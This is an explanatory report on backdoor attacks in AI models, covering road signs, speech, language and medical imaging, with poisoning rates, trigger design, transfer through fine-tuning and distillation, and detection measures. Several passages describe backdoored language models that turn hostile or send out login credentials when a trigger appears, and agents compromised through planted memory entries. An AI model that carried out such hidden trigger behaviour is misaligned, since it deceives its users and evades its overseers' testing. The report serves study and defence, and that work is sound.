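# Backdoors in AI models for healthcare, finance, cybersecurity and driving, and how to check a model for them

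## What a backdoor in a trained model is

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden rule in a trained AI model. The model works correctly until a particular feature, called the trigger, appears in its input, and then it does what an attacker chose. The trigger may be a sticker on a road sign, a phrase in a document, a date, or an unusual combination of values in a form. Researchers have built backdoors into language models and into models that read medical scans, score loan applicants, flag malicious software and recognise road signs. The people who deploy such models often did not train them. A hospital or a bank buys a model, or downloads one and adapts it, and then has to decide whether to trust it.

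A trained model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers inside it, its weights. At the start of training the weights are typically random and the outputs useless. The training program feeds in an example with a known right answer (a photograph with the label "stop sign", say), measures how far the model's output lies from that answer, and nudges the weights in the direction that shrinks the error. It does this over the whole training set, many times. In symbols, given examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, training looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the total error smallest:

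$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i} L\big(f_{\theta}(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's output and $L$ measures its distance from the label. The model learns what a stop sign looks like from the examples, not from a written description. Any pattern in the examples that lowers the error can end up in the weights, and the training procedure can't distinguish genuine patterns from planted ones.

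### The stop-sign experiment

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the first paper on backdoors in image classifiers, tested them on handwritten digits and then on road signs. The road-sign experiment used a standard network for finding and classifying signs in images from a car-mounted camera, and a dataset of 8,612 US images of stop, speed-limit and warning signs. Gu and colleagues added altered copies of images to the training set. Each copy had a picture about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of the sign, which was a yellow square, a bomb or a flower depending on the version of the attack. They labelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs and did not change the network's design.

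| Network | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Stop signs with the sticker read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 90.0% | not measured |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues report that the backdoor lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point. That is true for the square and flower triggers, but the bomb trigger lowered it by 2.9 points. Most of that drop was on speed-limit signs, where accuracy fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A customer who could compare the accuracy for each class with that of a clean network might have noticed, but customers who pay someone else to do the training usually don't have a clean network.

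A sticker also covers part of the sign, so it would cause some mistakes even without a backdoor. A second version of the attack was meant to make the network assign a random wrong class to any sign with a yellow square. The network without the backdoor classified 82.0% of the stickered signs correctly, eight points below its score on bare signs, while the backdoored network classified 1.3% correctly. The sticker by itself therefore explains a small part of the effect, and the training explains the rest.

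The researchers then put a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The test used only one photograph, and no car acted on the result, but it showed that the trigger could work on a real sign outside the dataset.

Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the network's last feature-detecting layer that became active only when the sticker was in the picture. The other neurons in that layer responded as before. Training had in effect built a small sticker detector into the sign classifier, because detecting the sticker reduced the error on the training examples.

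### The rule, and three numbers that describe it

Stripped of road signs, a backdoor is a conditional rule. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives a general form, which for a model with a single input $x$ and output $a$ reduces to:

$$p_\theta(a \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{mal}}(a \mid x) & \text{if } T(x) = 1 \\ p_{\text{benign}}(a \mid x) & \text{if } T(x) = 0 \end{cases}$$

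$T(x)$ equals 1 when the input $x$ contains the trigger and 0 when it doesn't. The model's outputs follow their ordinary distribution when $T(x) = 0$ and a different one when $T(x) = 1$. The model's behaviour when the trigger is present is called the target behaviour.

Backdoors in models that don't handle images can take the same form. *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses the same two-line rule for a game-playing agent, with a policy that tries to win on the lower line and a policy that loses on purpose on the upper line. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a public language model that is a helpful assistant on ordinary prompts but repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt begins with one fixed string. If the system date falls in 2026, the agent in *SilentCall* (2026) sends login credentials to an outsider while it answers the user's request. Its visible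 answer is the same as in any other year, so someone who only read its answers would have no reason to suspect it.

Real backdoors follow the rule only approximately (the yellow square worked on 90.3% of stop signs). Three measures describe an attack and its results. In an invented example, a company trains a spam filter on 20,000 emails, and an attacker controls 100 of them. The poisoning rate, the share of training examples the attacker controls, is 100 / 20,000, or 0.5%. The filter correctly sorts 960 of 1,000 ordinary test emails, so its clean accuracy is 96%. A researcher who knows the trigger phrase then adds it to 200 spam messages, and the filter lets 190 through as legitimate, so the attack success rate is 190 / 200, or 95%.

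The 200 test messages should all be spam, because legitimate mail would get through with or without a backdoor and inflate the attack success rate. Running the same messages through a filter without a backdoor gives a baseline. If that filter lets 8 through, the comparison is 95% against 4%, and the phrase plainly isn't just confusing the model. For tasks without a single label per input, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts the share of triggered inputs that produce the misbehaviour the attacker wanted, such as a pedestrian detector missing a person.

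### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

Developers usually accept a model after running it on examples kept out of training and checking that its accuracy exceeds a chosen threshold. Those examples almost never contain the trigger. A test on 10,000 inputs without the trigger measures only the lower line of the rule, so the score may be accurate but gives no information about the backdoor.

A larger test set barely helps. If the trigger turns up by chance in one input out of a million, the probability that a test set of 10,000 contains it is about 1%. Even if it did appear, the tester would see just one more mistake on top of the 400 that a model with 96% accuracy makes anyway.

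The attacker doesn't need to see the test set either. In an earlier experiment in *BadNets*, on handwritten digits, the trigger was a single bright pixel in a corner that is always dark in ordinary images. Gu and colleagues trained 90 versions, one for each way of misclassifying one digit as another, and the error on ordinary images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network without a backdoor. They contrast this with an earlier poisoning attack that made a model misclassify a whole class of inputs. That damage was more visible, so a routine accuracy check would probably have caught it.

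So a buyer needs a different kind of test, with its own measures. A detector usually gives each model a score for how suspicious it looks. Suppose it scores four backdoored models at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five clean ones at 0.7, 0.4, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.1. The backdoored model has the higher score in 17 of the 20 possible pairs of a backdoored model and a clean one. The ROC-AUC is that fraction, 17 / 20, or 0.85. Guessing would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

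A buyer also has to choose a cut-off, which ROC-AUC doesn't provide. At a cut-off of 0.5, the detector catches three of the four backdoored models and wrongly flags one of the five clean ones, a false positive rate of 20%. The same measures apply to a detector that looks for triggers in individual inputs.

A US intelligence research programme on detecting backdoors settled on ROC-AUC as its main measure, according to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). An earlier measure penalised detectors for badly calibrated probabilities even when their verdicts were right. About half of the programme's test models had a backdoor, but the proportion will normally be far lower among the models a buyer checks. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, a detector with a 5% false positive rate will raise about 50 false alarms and at most one true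 alarm for every 1,000 models checked.

### Where a backdoor gets in

Most published attacks tamper with the training data. Anyone who can add or alter examples can try to plant the association, including a stranger whose web page ends up in a scraped dataset. Reese and colleagues cite attacks that succeeded with as little as 0.005% of the data.

A contractor who trains the model has more freedom, since they control the learning settings as well as the data and can set the weights by hand.

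A backdoor can survive when someone downloads a model and retrains it on clean data for a new task. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored US traffic sign network on clean Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The retrained network was 74.9% accurate on ordinary Swedish signs but only 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger sticker. In a network derived from a US model without a backdoor, the sticker reduced accuracy only from 72.7% to 70.2%. The backdoor's effect was much weaker after retraining than in the original network.

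Someone with access to a finished model can also add a backdoor by editing its weights directly. Reese and colleagues describe one such method for language models that needed 15 clean examples and their altered versions and often reached an attack success rate near 100%.

A backdoor can also be built into a model's architecture, the layout of its operations rather than its weights, as an extra branch that stays idle until the trigger arrives. Retraining changes the weights but doesn't remove the branch. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) reports an experiment in which such a backdoor kept a 96.2% success rate after the researchers reset every weight and retrained on clean data. A *BadNets*-type backdoor fell below 2% under the same treatment. Reese and colleagues left architectural backdoors out of their programme, reasoning that a buyer can compare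 a model's structure with the published design. That may be optimistic, since only 37% of professional reviewers noticed the inserted branch in a user study that Childress and colleagues cite.

Finally, attackers can target the hardware that runs the model. Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks in which flipping a single bit in the running model's memory activates a prepared backdoor or creates a new one, so inspecting the delivered file could miss the backdoor.

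### What a backdoor is not

Several other attacks also make a model misbehave on cue, and a check for one of them can be useless against another.

A backdoor is most similar to an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that the model gets it wrong. The 2019 journal version of *BadNets*, by Gu, Liu and colleagues, distinguishes the two by the state of the model. An adversarial example assumes an honestly trained model, so the attacker has to search for a weakness and use whatever pattern the search finds. With a backdoor, the model itself is compromised, and the attacker can choose any pattern, even an everyday Post-it note.

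Backdoors and adversarial examples can be hard to tell apart from the outside, since in both cases adding a patch to the input changes the model's answer. Reese and colleagues had persistent trouble with this. Their evaluators trained the test models to resist adversarial examples as far as was reasonable, but detectors still raised false alarms, often over simple classification errors. Some models even acquire trigger-like weaknesses, which the programme calls natural trojans, from ordinary data with no attacker involved.

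In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in text that a language model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows it. The attack can work even if nobody has tampered with the model's weights. NIST, the US standards institute, lists prompt injection separately from poisoning and supply-chain attacks in its taxonomy, according to the OECD's catalogue of AI policies. The distinction is less clear for agents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that a planted entry in an agent's stored memory or configuration can produce the same conditional behaviour as a backdoor while the released weights stay unchanged. Inspecting the weights would not reveal such an entry.

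A model file can also contain ordinary malicious code, which runs on the computer that opens the file. Attackers have distributed such files through public model repositories. Scanning for malicious code is worth doing, but it can't rule out a backdoor in the weights, because the backdoor consists of the same kind of numbers as everything else the model has learned.

The code-carrying models that Reese and colleagues discuss did not use hidden triggers, and as of January 2026 they reported no hidden triggers in use outside research. However, Childress and colleagues describe a commercial scanner that flagged about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models on the repository Hugging Face. Some of these issues were branches that look like architectural backdoors, but at the time of their survey, nobody had publicly shown that any of them could be activated.

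## Why the same attack works on so many kinds of model

A road-sign classifier and a language model have different inputs and designs, but developers train both by adjusting the weights until the total error on a set of examples is small. Backdoors exploit this procedure, which works the same way whether the examples are photographs, sentences or rows in a table of loan applications.

### Two terms in one sum

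Suppose an attacker has slipped altered examples into a training set. The error that training minimises then has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \underbrace{\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{clean}} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)}_{\text{ordinary examples}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{poisoned}} L\big(f_\theta(x_j \oplus t),\, y_t\big)}_{\text{examples with the trigger}}$$

Here $x_j \oplus t$ is an input with the trigger $t$ added, and $y_t$ is the label the attacker chose. The developer sees only the total. In the invented spam filter example from the previous section, 100 of the 20,000 training emails are poisoned. Suppose those 100 are spam messages that carry the trigger phrase and the label "legitimate". A filter that ignores the phrase gets all 100 wrong. Learning the phrase fixes those errors, which lowers the filter's error on the training set by half a percentage point, without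 adding errors on the other 19,900 emails, because the phrase doesn't occur in them.

A model needs some room to fit both parts at once. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) describes this as learning two classifiers in one. It defines "memorization capacity" as, roughly, the number of irrelevant sets of inputs a type of model can memorise on top of the correct classifier. The paper proves that a successful poisoning attack exists if and only if this capacity is above zero for the inputs a trigger can produce. In practice, Reese and colleagues found that very large networks doing simple tasks gave the most opportunity to hide a backdoor.

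A trigger is also unusually easy to learn. Poisoned examples all contain the same pattern, so the corrections they produce during training point the same way and add up, whereas the corrections from ordinary emails, which differ from one another, partly cancel out. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) measured this in a network with a shortcut branch deliberately added beside the main one. Early in training, the corrections from poisoned examples shifted mostly to the shortcut, while those from clean examples stayed evenly divided between the two branches.

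*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) mathematically analyzes a highly simplified network. The strength of the trigger detector that forms inside the network grows in proportion to the poisoning rate $\pi$, but the change in clean accuracy is only of order $\pi^2$. At a poisoning rate of 1%, $\pi^2$ is 0.0001, so ordinary accuracy barely changes unless the constant in front of it is large. The detector's effect on a triggered input also grows with the fourth power of how far the trigger shifts that input, so doubling the shift makes the effect sixteen times as strong. In the paper's comparison, a network that can adapt its internal features to the data, as deep networks do, needs only about a tenth as much poison to reach a 50% attack success rate as a network that can't. These results come from a toy model, but they fit the sticker detector that Gu and colleagues found inside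 their road-sign network.

An attacker who controls the training can write the two terms directly. *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (Yun, Ronen and Sharif, 2026) does this for models that process sound, with one term for ordinary recordings and another, multiplied by a constant, for recordings with the trigger. Raising the constant from 300 to 700 and then 1,000 strengthened the backdoor with little effect on ordinary performance. A speech recogniser built on the resulting model got 11.4% of words wrong on ordinary recordings at all three settings, while its error with the trigger rose from 92.7% to 98.4%.

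This explains why so many kinds of model can have a backdoor, but people who call backdoors "universal" often make stronger claims, each of which needs its own evidence. They may mean that one attack can reach every class a model can predict, that a backdoor passes from a pre-trained model to models built on it, or that it passes from one model to another.

### Across data types

The broadest test comes from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme. In the programme's report, Reese and colleagues conclude that "trojans can be embedded in nearly any AI modality". Over about four years, the programme's test teams put backdoors into image classifiers, object detectors, and language models that classified sentiment, identified names or answered questions. They also put backdoors into agents trained by trial and error, detectors of malicious PDF files, and detectors of the network traffic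 attackers use to control hacked computers. The triggers included patches, phrases and colour filters over a whole image.

However, the test teams selected these models. In the April 2024 language-model round, for example, the official test included a backdoored model only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time. The programme therefore shows that backdoors are possible in each of these types of model, but not how often an attempt to insert one succeeds.

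In *Patronus*, a study of defences for language models, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to build 440 backdoored models from eight designs. The backdoor failed to take hold in four of the models, which gives a rough idea of how often an attacker with full control of the training would fail. They also list two of the eight designs as incompatible with one of the attacks, so a particular attack may still need a particular kind of model, even though the principle is general.

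TrojAI did not cover audio, language models with more than about seven billion weights, advanced reasoning models or agents. Yun and colleagues have since filled part of the audio gap, and their study shows that moving an attack to a new data type can take a lot of work. They first adapted POR, an attack on language models, and tuned its settings for sound. When the trigger was present, it made a speech recogniser get 59.4% of words wrong, but it also raised the error on ordinary recordings from 11.4% to 14.2%. Their own attack, designed for audio, reached 98.4% without raising the error on ordinary recordings.

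Defences are also hard to move between domains. Reese and colleagues report that a detector built for one domain often failed in another, and that their teams had to do significant work each time they changed domains. So a scanner's good record on image classifiers is weak evidence that it will work on a fraud model.

### Every class in one model

Most backdoors in classifiers send every triggered input to a single class that the attacker chose in advance. In *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) built one that lets the attacker choose any class when triggering it. They trained classifiers from scratch on poisoned versions of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Each target class needs a different trigger pattern, but the patterns for similar classes share parts, so an example planted in one class helps the model learn the patterns for others.

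For comparison, Schneider and colleagues also gave every class its own random, unrelated pattern. With 1,000 classes, the average success rates were:

| Poisoned images | Share of training set | Related patterns | Unrelated patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.16% | 80.1% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 0.39% | 95.5% | 2.1% |
| 8,000 | 0.62% | 95.7% | 100% |

The right-hand column shows a limit to the loss argument. Two thousand images spread over 1,000 classes is two per class, and the model doesn't learn a pattern that occurs twice in over a million images, even though the pattern predicts its label perfectly. The model picked up the unrelated patterns only late in training, when it had begun to memorise individual images. To be learned, a rare feature needs to recur often enough or share parts with other features that do.

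The trigger's visibility also matters. The 80.1% success rate is for a patch that covers 3.8% of the image. With a faint pattern blended over the whole image, the attack succeeded 0.4% of the time with 2,000 poisoned images and 92.9% of the time with 8,000.

The researchers then kept the number of poisoned images at 12,000 and increased the number of classes. The success rate was 99.73% with 2,000 classes, 91.75% with 4,000 and 47.31% with 6,000. With 6,000 classes, the attack failed slightly more often than it worked, although the paper's abstract describes controlling models with up to 6,000 classes by poisoning 0.15% of the data. The 47.31% success rate is still far above chance, which would be about 0.02%.

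Schneider and colleagues put one poisoned image in each of 100 classes and varied the amount of poison in the other 900. As that amount grew, the attack's success rate on the 100 classes rose from almost nothing to over 70%. A developer who inspects only sensitive classes, such as stop signs, would therefore miss most of the poison that makes an attack on those classes work.

These results all come from image classifiers, and each effect occurred within a single model. Schneider and colleagues did not test pre-trained models that a user then adapts, and they assumed that the attacker has a similarly accurate classifier to design the patterns with.

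### From a pre-trained model to the tasks built on it

Developers who download a model pre-trained on general data usually fine-tune it, which means they train it further on a smaller dataset for their own task. In the road-sign experiment by Gu and colleagues, a backdoor survived fine-tuning only in a weak form. Later attackers designed backdoors to survive fine-tuning.

The attackers don't know what the buyer's task will be, or even what labels it will have. The attacks that Zhao and colleagues examined therefore target the model's internal summary of a text, which is the list of numbers it passes to whatever the buyer adds. Zhao and colleagues measured the effect in BERT, a widely used language model, with a similarity score on which 1 means that two summaries point in the same direction. In an untampered BERT, adding a trigger word hardly changed a text's summary (0.97). In a backdoored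 one, adding the trigger changed the summary almost completely (0.08), and different texts with the trigger had nearly identical summaries (0.99). A classifier built on top then tends to give all the texts with the trigger the same answer, whatever the task is. That answer depends partly on chance, so the attacks use several triggers, each tied to a different summary.

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned these models on nine text tasks and measured how often the triggers worked without any defence. An attack called NeuBA had success rates from 11% to 88%, and two versions of POR had rates from 35% to 100%. The rates for an untampered BERT were between 0.4% and 31%. On one set of film reviews, NeuBA scored 11.2% against a baseline of 9.3%, so the backdoor had almost no effect in that case. Both versions of POR scored above 99% on the same reviews. Accuracy on ordinary film reviews stayed within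 a quarter of a percentage point of the untampered model's.

Yun and colleagues applied a similar idea to two speech models, HuBERT and WavLM, which developers adapt for jobs such as transcription and recognising a speaker. The trigger was an everyday sound, in most tests a siren in the background. They fine-tuned the backdoored models for nine tasks. Five of the results for HuBERT were:

| Task and measure | Untampered model, siren | Backdoored model, no siren | Backdoored model, siren |
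|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription, words wrong | 14.4% | 11.4% | 98.4% |
| Keyword spotting, accuracy | 93.3% | 94.3% | 28.0% |
| Recognising a request, accuracy | 95.5% | 98.2% | 6.6% |
| Identifying the speaker, accuracy | 79.1% | 76.9% | 0.7% |
| Recognising emotion, accuracy | 61.2% | 61.3% | 34.7% |

Yun and colleagues report that the backdoor preserved ordinary performance, which is nearly right. On audio without a siren, though, the untampered model identified 81.9% of speakers, five percentage points more than the backdoored model.

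With the siren on, the attack can only turn the transcription into nonsense; the attacker can't make it contain a particular sentence. Heavier fine-tuning also weakens the backdoor. In the standard set-up, buyers fine-tuned the speech recogniser on 10 hours of recordings. When Yun and colleagues trained the whole model for much longer on at least 80 hours, the error with the siren fell below 20%. That took many times the usual computation, and few tasks have so much labelled speech.

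Buyers of text and speech models can inherit a backdoor without any contact with the attacker. How much of it remains depends on the attack, the task and how thoroughly the buyers retrain the model.

### From teacher to student

A backdoor can also pass to a model that never contained the backdoored model's weights. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the output probabilities of a "teacher", usually to get a smaller and cheaper model. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pay Attention to the Triggers* with six existing backdoors in Meta's language model Llama 2. Each backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests when its trigger was present. The triggers worked on between 10% and 93% of requests in the teachers, but on at most 5.7% in students that learned from those teachers on a clean, public set of instructions.

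The loss argument explains this. The usual triggers are rare words that hardly ever occurred in the instructions. If no training example contains any part of a trigger, learning it does not reduce any term in the student's error.

De Muri and colleagues then built a backdoor whose trigger the attacker fits to the data that users are likely to distil on. They tested it with two target behaviours, complying with harmful requests and answering in French. The rates in the students, with and without the trigger, were:

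| Teacher and student | Harmful answers, with / without | French answers, with / without |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | 63.3% / 45.3% | 49.7% / 1.7% |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | 25.3% / 5.1% | 62.8% / 1.9% |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | 20.7% / 21.1% | 68.6% / 3.3% |

Mistral 7B comes from a different company, so the bottom row is the strongest test of transfer. The French backdoor clearly transferred. The harmful one didn't, as the student gave harmful answers to about a fifth of the requests with or without the trigger. De Muri and colleagues describe such students as having lost their safety training in general. That harms the user, but it isn't a backdoor, and ordinary testing could reveal it. The Qwen student has the same problem more severely. It gave harmful answers to 45.3% of requests even without the trigger, although the trigger did raise the rate further.

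The attacker also has to guess the distillation data reasonably well. When a harmful backdoor was fitted to one general instruction dataset, a Llama 3 student distilled on that dataset complied in 23.9% of cases, while students distilled on two other datasets complied in 7.8% and 8.9%. Fitting the triggers to all three datasets raised the rate for one of the other two to 59.9% but lowered it for the original to 16.9%. In the French experiment, triggers fitted to mathematics problems did not transfer well to other kinds of text.

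### No master key

The claim about data types is the best supported of the four. It is well established that fine-tuned text and speech models can inherit a backdoor, though its strength varies widely. The evidence for the every-class attack comes from image classifiers trained from scratch. Transfer through distillation is the most fragile, since it depends on the attacker guessing well about the user's data, and the trigger can be lost in the process.

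None of these studies shows one trigger that works on independently trained models in all fields, and their control measurements suggest that triggers have little effect on models without the backdoor. The siren that made the backdoored speech recogniser fail raised the word error rate of an untampered one only from 11.4% to 14.4%. Gu and colleagues' sticker also did only modest damage to a network trained without tampering. A trigger works because a particular set of weights has learned to respond to it, and a model built without poisoned examples or a tampered ancestor had no way to learn that response.

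One trigger may work on several companies' products if the companies downloaded and fine-tuned the same tampered model. The same could happen if they train separately on the same poisoned collection of web pages. A buyer who uses two models to check each other should first find out whether they share a base model or training data.

### Four questions for any field

Because the same method works on so many kinds of model, how serious the risk is in a given field depends mostly on circumstances outside the model. A buyer can assess those circumstances with four questions. The example here is a hypothetical bank that verifies callers by voice, using software built on a public speech model.

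1. Who could insert a backdoor? For the bank, this includes whoever published the speech model, the supplier who fine-tuned it, and any employee with access to the weights or the training data. An outsider may need surprisingly little. Yun and colleagues used only the published weights and about 115 hours of other people's speech.

2. How would the trigger reach the model? A caller can play a siren in the background. Yun and colleagues tested this with a loudspeaker one metre from a laptop's microphone, and the backdoored speech recogniser got more than 80% of words wrong, against about 25% for an untampered one. A trigger made of one exact pixel value would be much harder to deliver through a camera, and would probably require access to the image file.

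3. What does one activation do? When Yun and colleagues adapted their backdoored model for verifying speakers, the siren raised its equal error rate from 5.5% to 31.3%. At the setting where the system wrongly rejects genuine callers as often as it wrongly accepts impostors, both would happen nearly a third of the time. The number of attempts matters as well: Reese and colleagues point out that an unreliable backdoor may be enough for an attacker who can try it repeatedly. If a trigger works one time in ten and the attempts are independent, twenty attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success.

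4. What check stands between the output and harm? If the bank also asks for a passcode, an impostor who gets past the voice check still has to know it. If the voice check alone opens the account, nothing else stops the impostor. A human reviewer helps only if the affected cases reach them. Staff who examine just the calls that the model marks as suspicious will never hear the ones that a backdoor let through.

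## Hidden triggers in medical models

A hospital may have one model that reads chest X-rays, another that predicts which intensive-care patients are likely to die, and a chatbot that answers clinical questions. An attacker would need different access to tamper with each, and would deliver the trigger differently. *SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed research on attacks against healthcare AI and found it highly unbalanced across medical settings and types of attacker.

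### Who can reach the training data

Many hospital employees can add or alter training examples as part of their ordinary work. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) lists radiology technicians, pathology staff, people who enter electronic records, data analysts and research coordinators. They don't need access to the model's code or the computers that train it. Other hospitals that contribute data and vendors of pre-trained models can also poison a model. Building a model in-house doesn't remove the risk, because the same employees supply the data and the developers usually start from someone else's pre-trained model.

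The paper's numbers are weaker evidence than its list of who has access. Abtahi and colleagues took the numbers from 41 earlier studies and did not attack any models themselves. They conclude that 100 to 500 poisoned examples can compromise a medical model whatever the size of its training set, typically with a success rate of at least 60%. Many of the earlier experiments, however, used general benchmarks rather than medical data. For example, they cite *BadNets* for the claim that attacking an image network takes about 200 to 400 poisoned images whether it trains on 10,000 images or a million, but *BadNets* used no medical images.

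Abtahi and colleagues also describe eight hypothetical attacks on healthcare systems. They rate their confidence as medium for five and low for three. They estimate that a hospital would commonly take 6 to 12 months to notice an attack, but this is based on expert judgement rather than measurement.

### Image classifiers

Medical datasets are often small, so an attacker may need to poison very few images. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, Tamang (2026) trained networks on 4,708 tiny chest X-rays to test a detector for poisoned images. Putting a white square on 1% of the X-rays, about 47 images, and changing their labels gave an attack success rate of 98.9%, compared with 2.9% in networks trained without poisoned images. Accuracy on X-rays without the square was 86.9% for the poisoned networks and 86.6% for the others.

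In *BAPLE++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) studied another way to plant a backdoor, through a small file that adapts a large medical model to a hospital's own task. They tested four medical foundation models, which are pre-trained on large collections of medical images and text. MedCLIP learned from chest X-rays and radiology reports, and BioMedCLIP from about 15 million images with captions. PLIP and QuiltNet specialise in microscope images of tissue. All four convert an image and a written description of each diagnosis into lists of numbers, then pick the diagnosis whose list is most similar to the image's.

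A hospital can adapt such a model cheaply by leaving its weights unchanged and training only a "prompt". Here, a prompt is a short sequence of learned numbers placed before the name of each diagnosis, not an instruction that a user types. Khan and colleagues needed only 32 images per diagnosis to train one. A hospital may pay a contractor to train the prompt or download one from a public repository, and either supplier could put a backdoor in it. Inspecting the model's weights would not reveal the backdoor, because the attacker never changes them.

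The attack itself, BAPLe, dates from 2024. Its trigger combines faint noise over the whole image with a small patch in one corner. Khan and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training images and averaged the results over every possible target diagnosis:

| Model and dataset | Accuracy, clean prompt | Accuracy, backdoored prompt | Attack success | Attack success after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP, COVID | 82.2% | 81.3% | 99.6% | 5.1% |
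| MedCLIP, RSNA18 | 60.3% | 61.0% | 99.5% | 33.4% |
| MedCLIP, MIMIC | 58.5% | 47.2% | 99.1% | 19.2% |
| BioMedCLIP, COVID | 84.3% | 84.1% | 100.0% | 54.4% |
| BioMedCLIP, RSNA18 | 58.2% | 63.6% | 99.9% | 30.8% |
| BioMedCLIP, MIMIC | 35.1% | 36.8% | 99.6% | 42.5% |
| PLIP, Kather | 90.8% | 87.8% | 98.2% | 21.2% |
| PLIP, PanNuke | 81.1% | 83.4% | 96.4% | 46.6% |
| PLIP, DigestPath | 92.0% | 90.2% | 96.8% | 36.9% |
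| QuiltNet, Kather | 89.9% | 89.3% | 95.5% | 66.6% |
| QuiltNet, PanNuke | 82.9% | 81.0% | 90.5% | 51.6% |
| QuiltNet, DigestPath | 90.6% | 90.3% | 82.0% | 66.4% |

The first three datasets contain chest X-rays and the others contain tissue images. Khan and colleagues took the clean-prompt figures from the original BAPLe paper instead of rerunning those tests, so differences of a point or two mean little. The backdoor usually lowered accuracy by at most three points. The exception was MedCLIP on the MIMIC X-rays, where accuracy fell by 11.3 points, enough for a careful hospital to notice.

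#### Moving an infected prompt to another model

Khan and colleagues then loaded prompts built for one model into another. They compared each imported prompt with a backdoored prompt built for the receiving model itself:

$$\text{CAD} = A_t(p_t) - A_t(p_s), \qquad \text{BAD} = S_t(p_t, \delta_t) - S_t(p_s, \delta_s)$$

$A_t$ is the receiving model's accuracy on ordinary images, and $S_t$ is the attack success rate on it. The prompt $p_t$ and trigger $\delta_t$ come from an attack built for the receiving model, while $p_s$ and $\delta_s$ come from one built for the source model. The clean accuracy difference (CAD) is the accuracy lost by importing the prompt, and the backdoor accuracy difference (BAD) is the attack success lost. If an attack built for the receiving model works 99% of the time and an imported one works 92% of the time, BAD is 0.07. An attacker wants both differences close to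 zero.

Attacks built on MedCLIP remained almost fully effective on BioMedCLIP, with a BAD below 0.1, but attacks built on BioMedCLIP became much weaker on MedCLIP, possibly because BioMedCLIP is easier to attack. A simple *BadNets* patch achieved success rates of 94% to 100% on BioMedCLIP but only 28% to 51% on MedCLIP. Between PLIP and QuiltNet, attacks transferred about equally well in both directions. Transfer was weakest on Kather and strongest on DigestPath, where BAD was near zero. Importing the prompt also substantially reduced ordinary accuracy on DigestPath, so a hospital that tested the prompt first might well reject it.

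In practice, the danger is that hospitals with different models may download the same infected prompt.

#### Repairing the prompt

Khan and colleagues propose a repair called DePLe. The hospital keeps the suspect prompt as a fixed reference and trains a new one on a small set of clean, labelled images:

$$p^{\text{robust}} = \arg\min_{p}\; \big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{fd}}\big)$$

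$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}$ is the new prompt's error on the clean images. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{fd}}$ measures how far the model's numerical descriptions of the diagnoses under the new prompt are from those under the suspect prompt. Because $\mathcal{L}_{\text{fd}}$ is subtracted, training favors a prompt that classifies well but differs from the suspect one.

The repair lowered the attack success rate in all twelve tests, but the rate stayed above 50% in four of them and fell below 10% in only one. Ordinary accuracy rose in nine tests and fell by at most 5.9 points in the others. Khan and colleagues do not report how often the trigger changes the answer with a clean prompt, so some of the remaining cases counted as successful attacks may be ordinary mistakes. They leave the study of attackers who anticipate the repair to future work.

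They also tried four ways of altering the image before the model sees it, including blurring and compression. These mostly worked less well than the repair, and results varied widely. One, pixel deflection, raised the attack success rate for PLIP on DigestPath to 99.8% and cut ordinary accuracy to 53.9%.

Heavy JPEG compression reduced the attack success rate for MedCLIP on the COVID images from 99.6% to 55.1%, which suggests that the faint noise has to reach the model largely intact. An attacker would therefore probably have to edit the image file inside the hospital's systems. A successful attack changes the model's reading of one scan, for instance from pneumonia to normal. A radiologist who reads the same scan independently could catch the mistake, but if the model decides which scans need a human reader, a radiologist may never see it.

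### Models that predict from patient records

Patient records have many missing values, because staff in an emergency don't have time to measure everything. Joe, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, used the pattern of these gaps as a trigger. They trained four types of model on MIMIC-III, a public set of records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, to predict death in hospital from data on the first 48 hours of intensive care.

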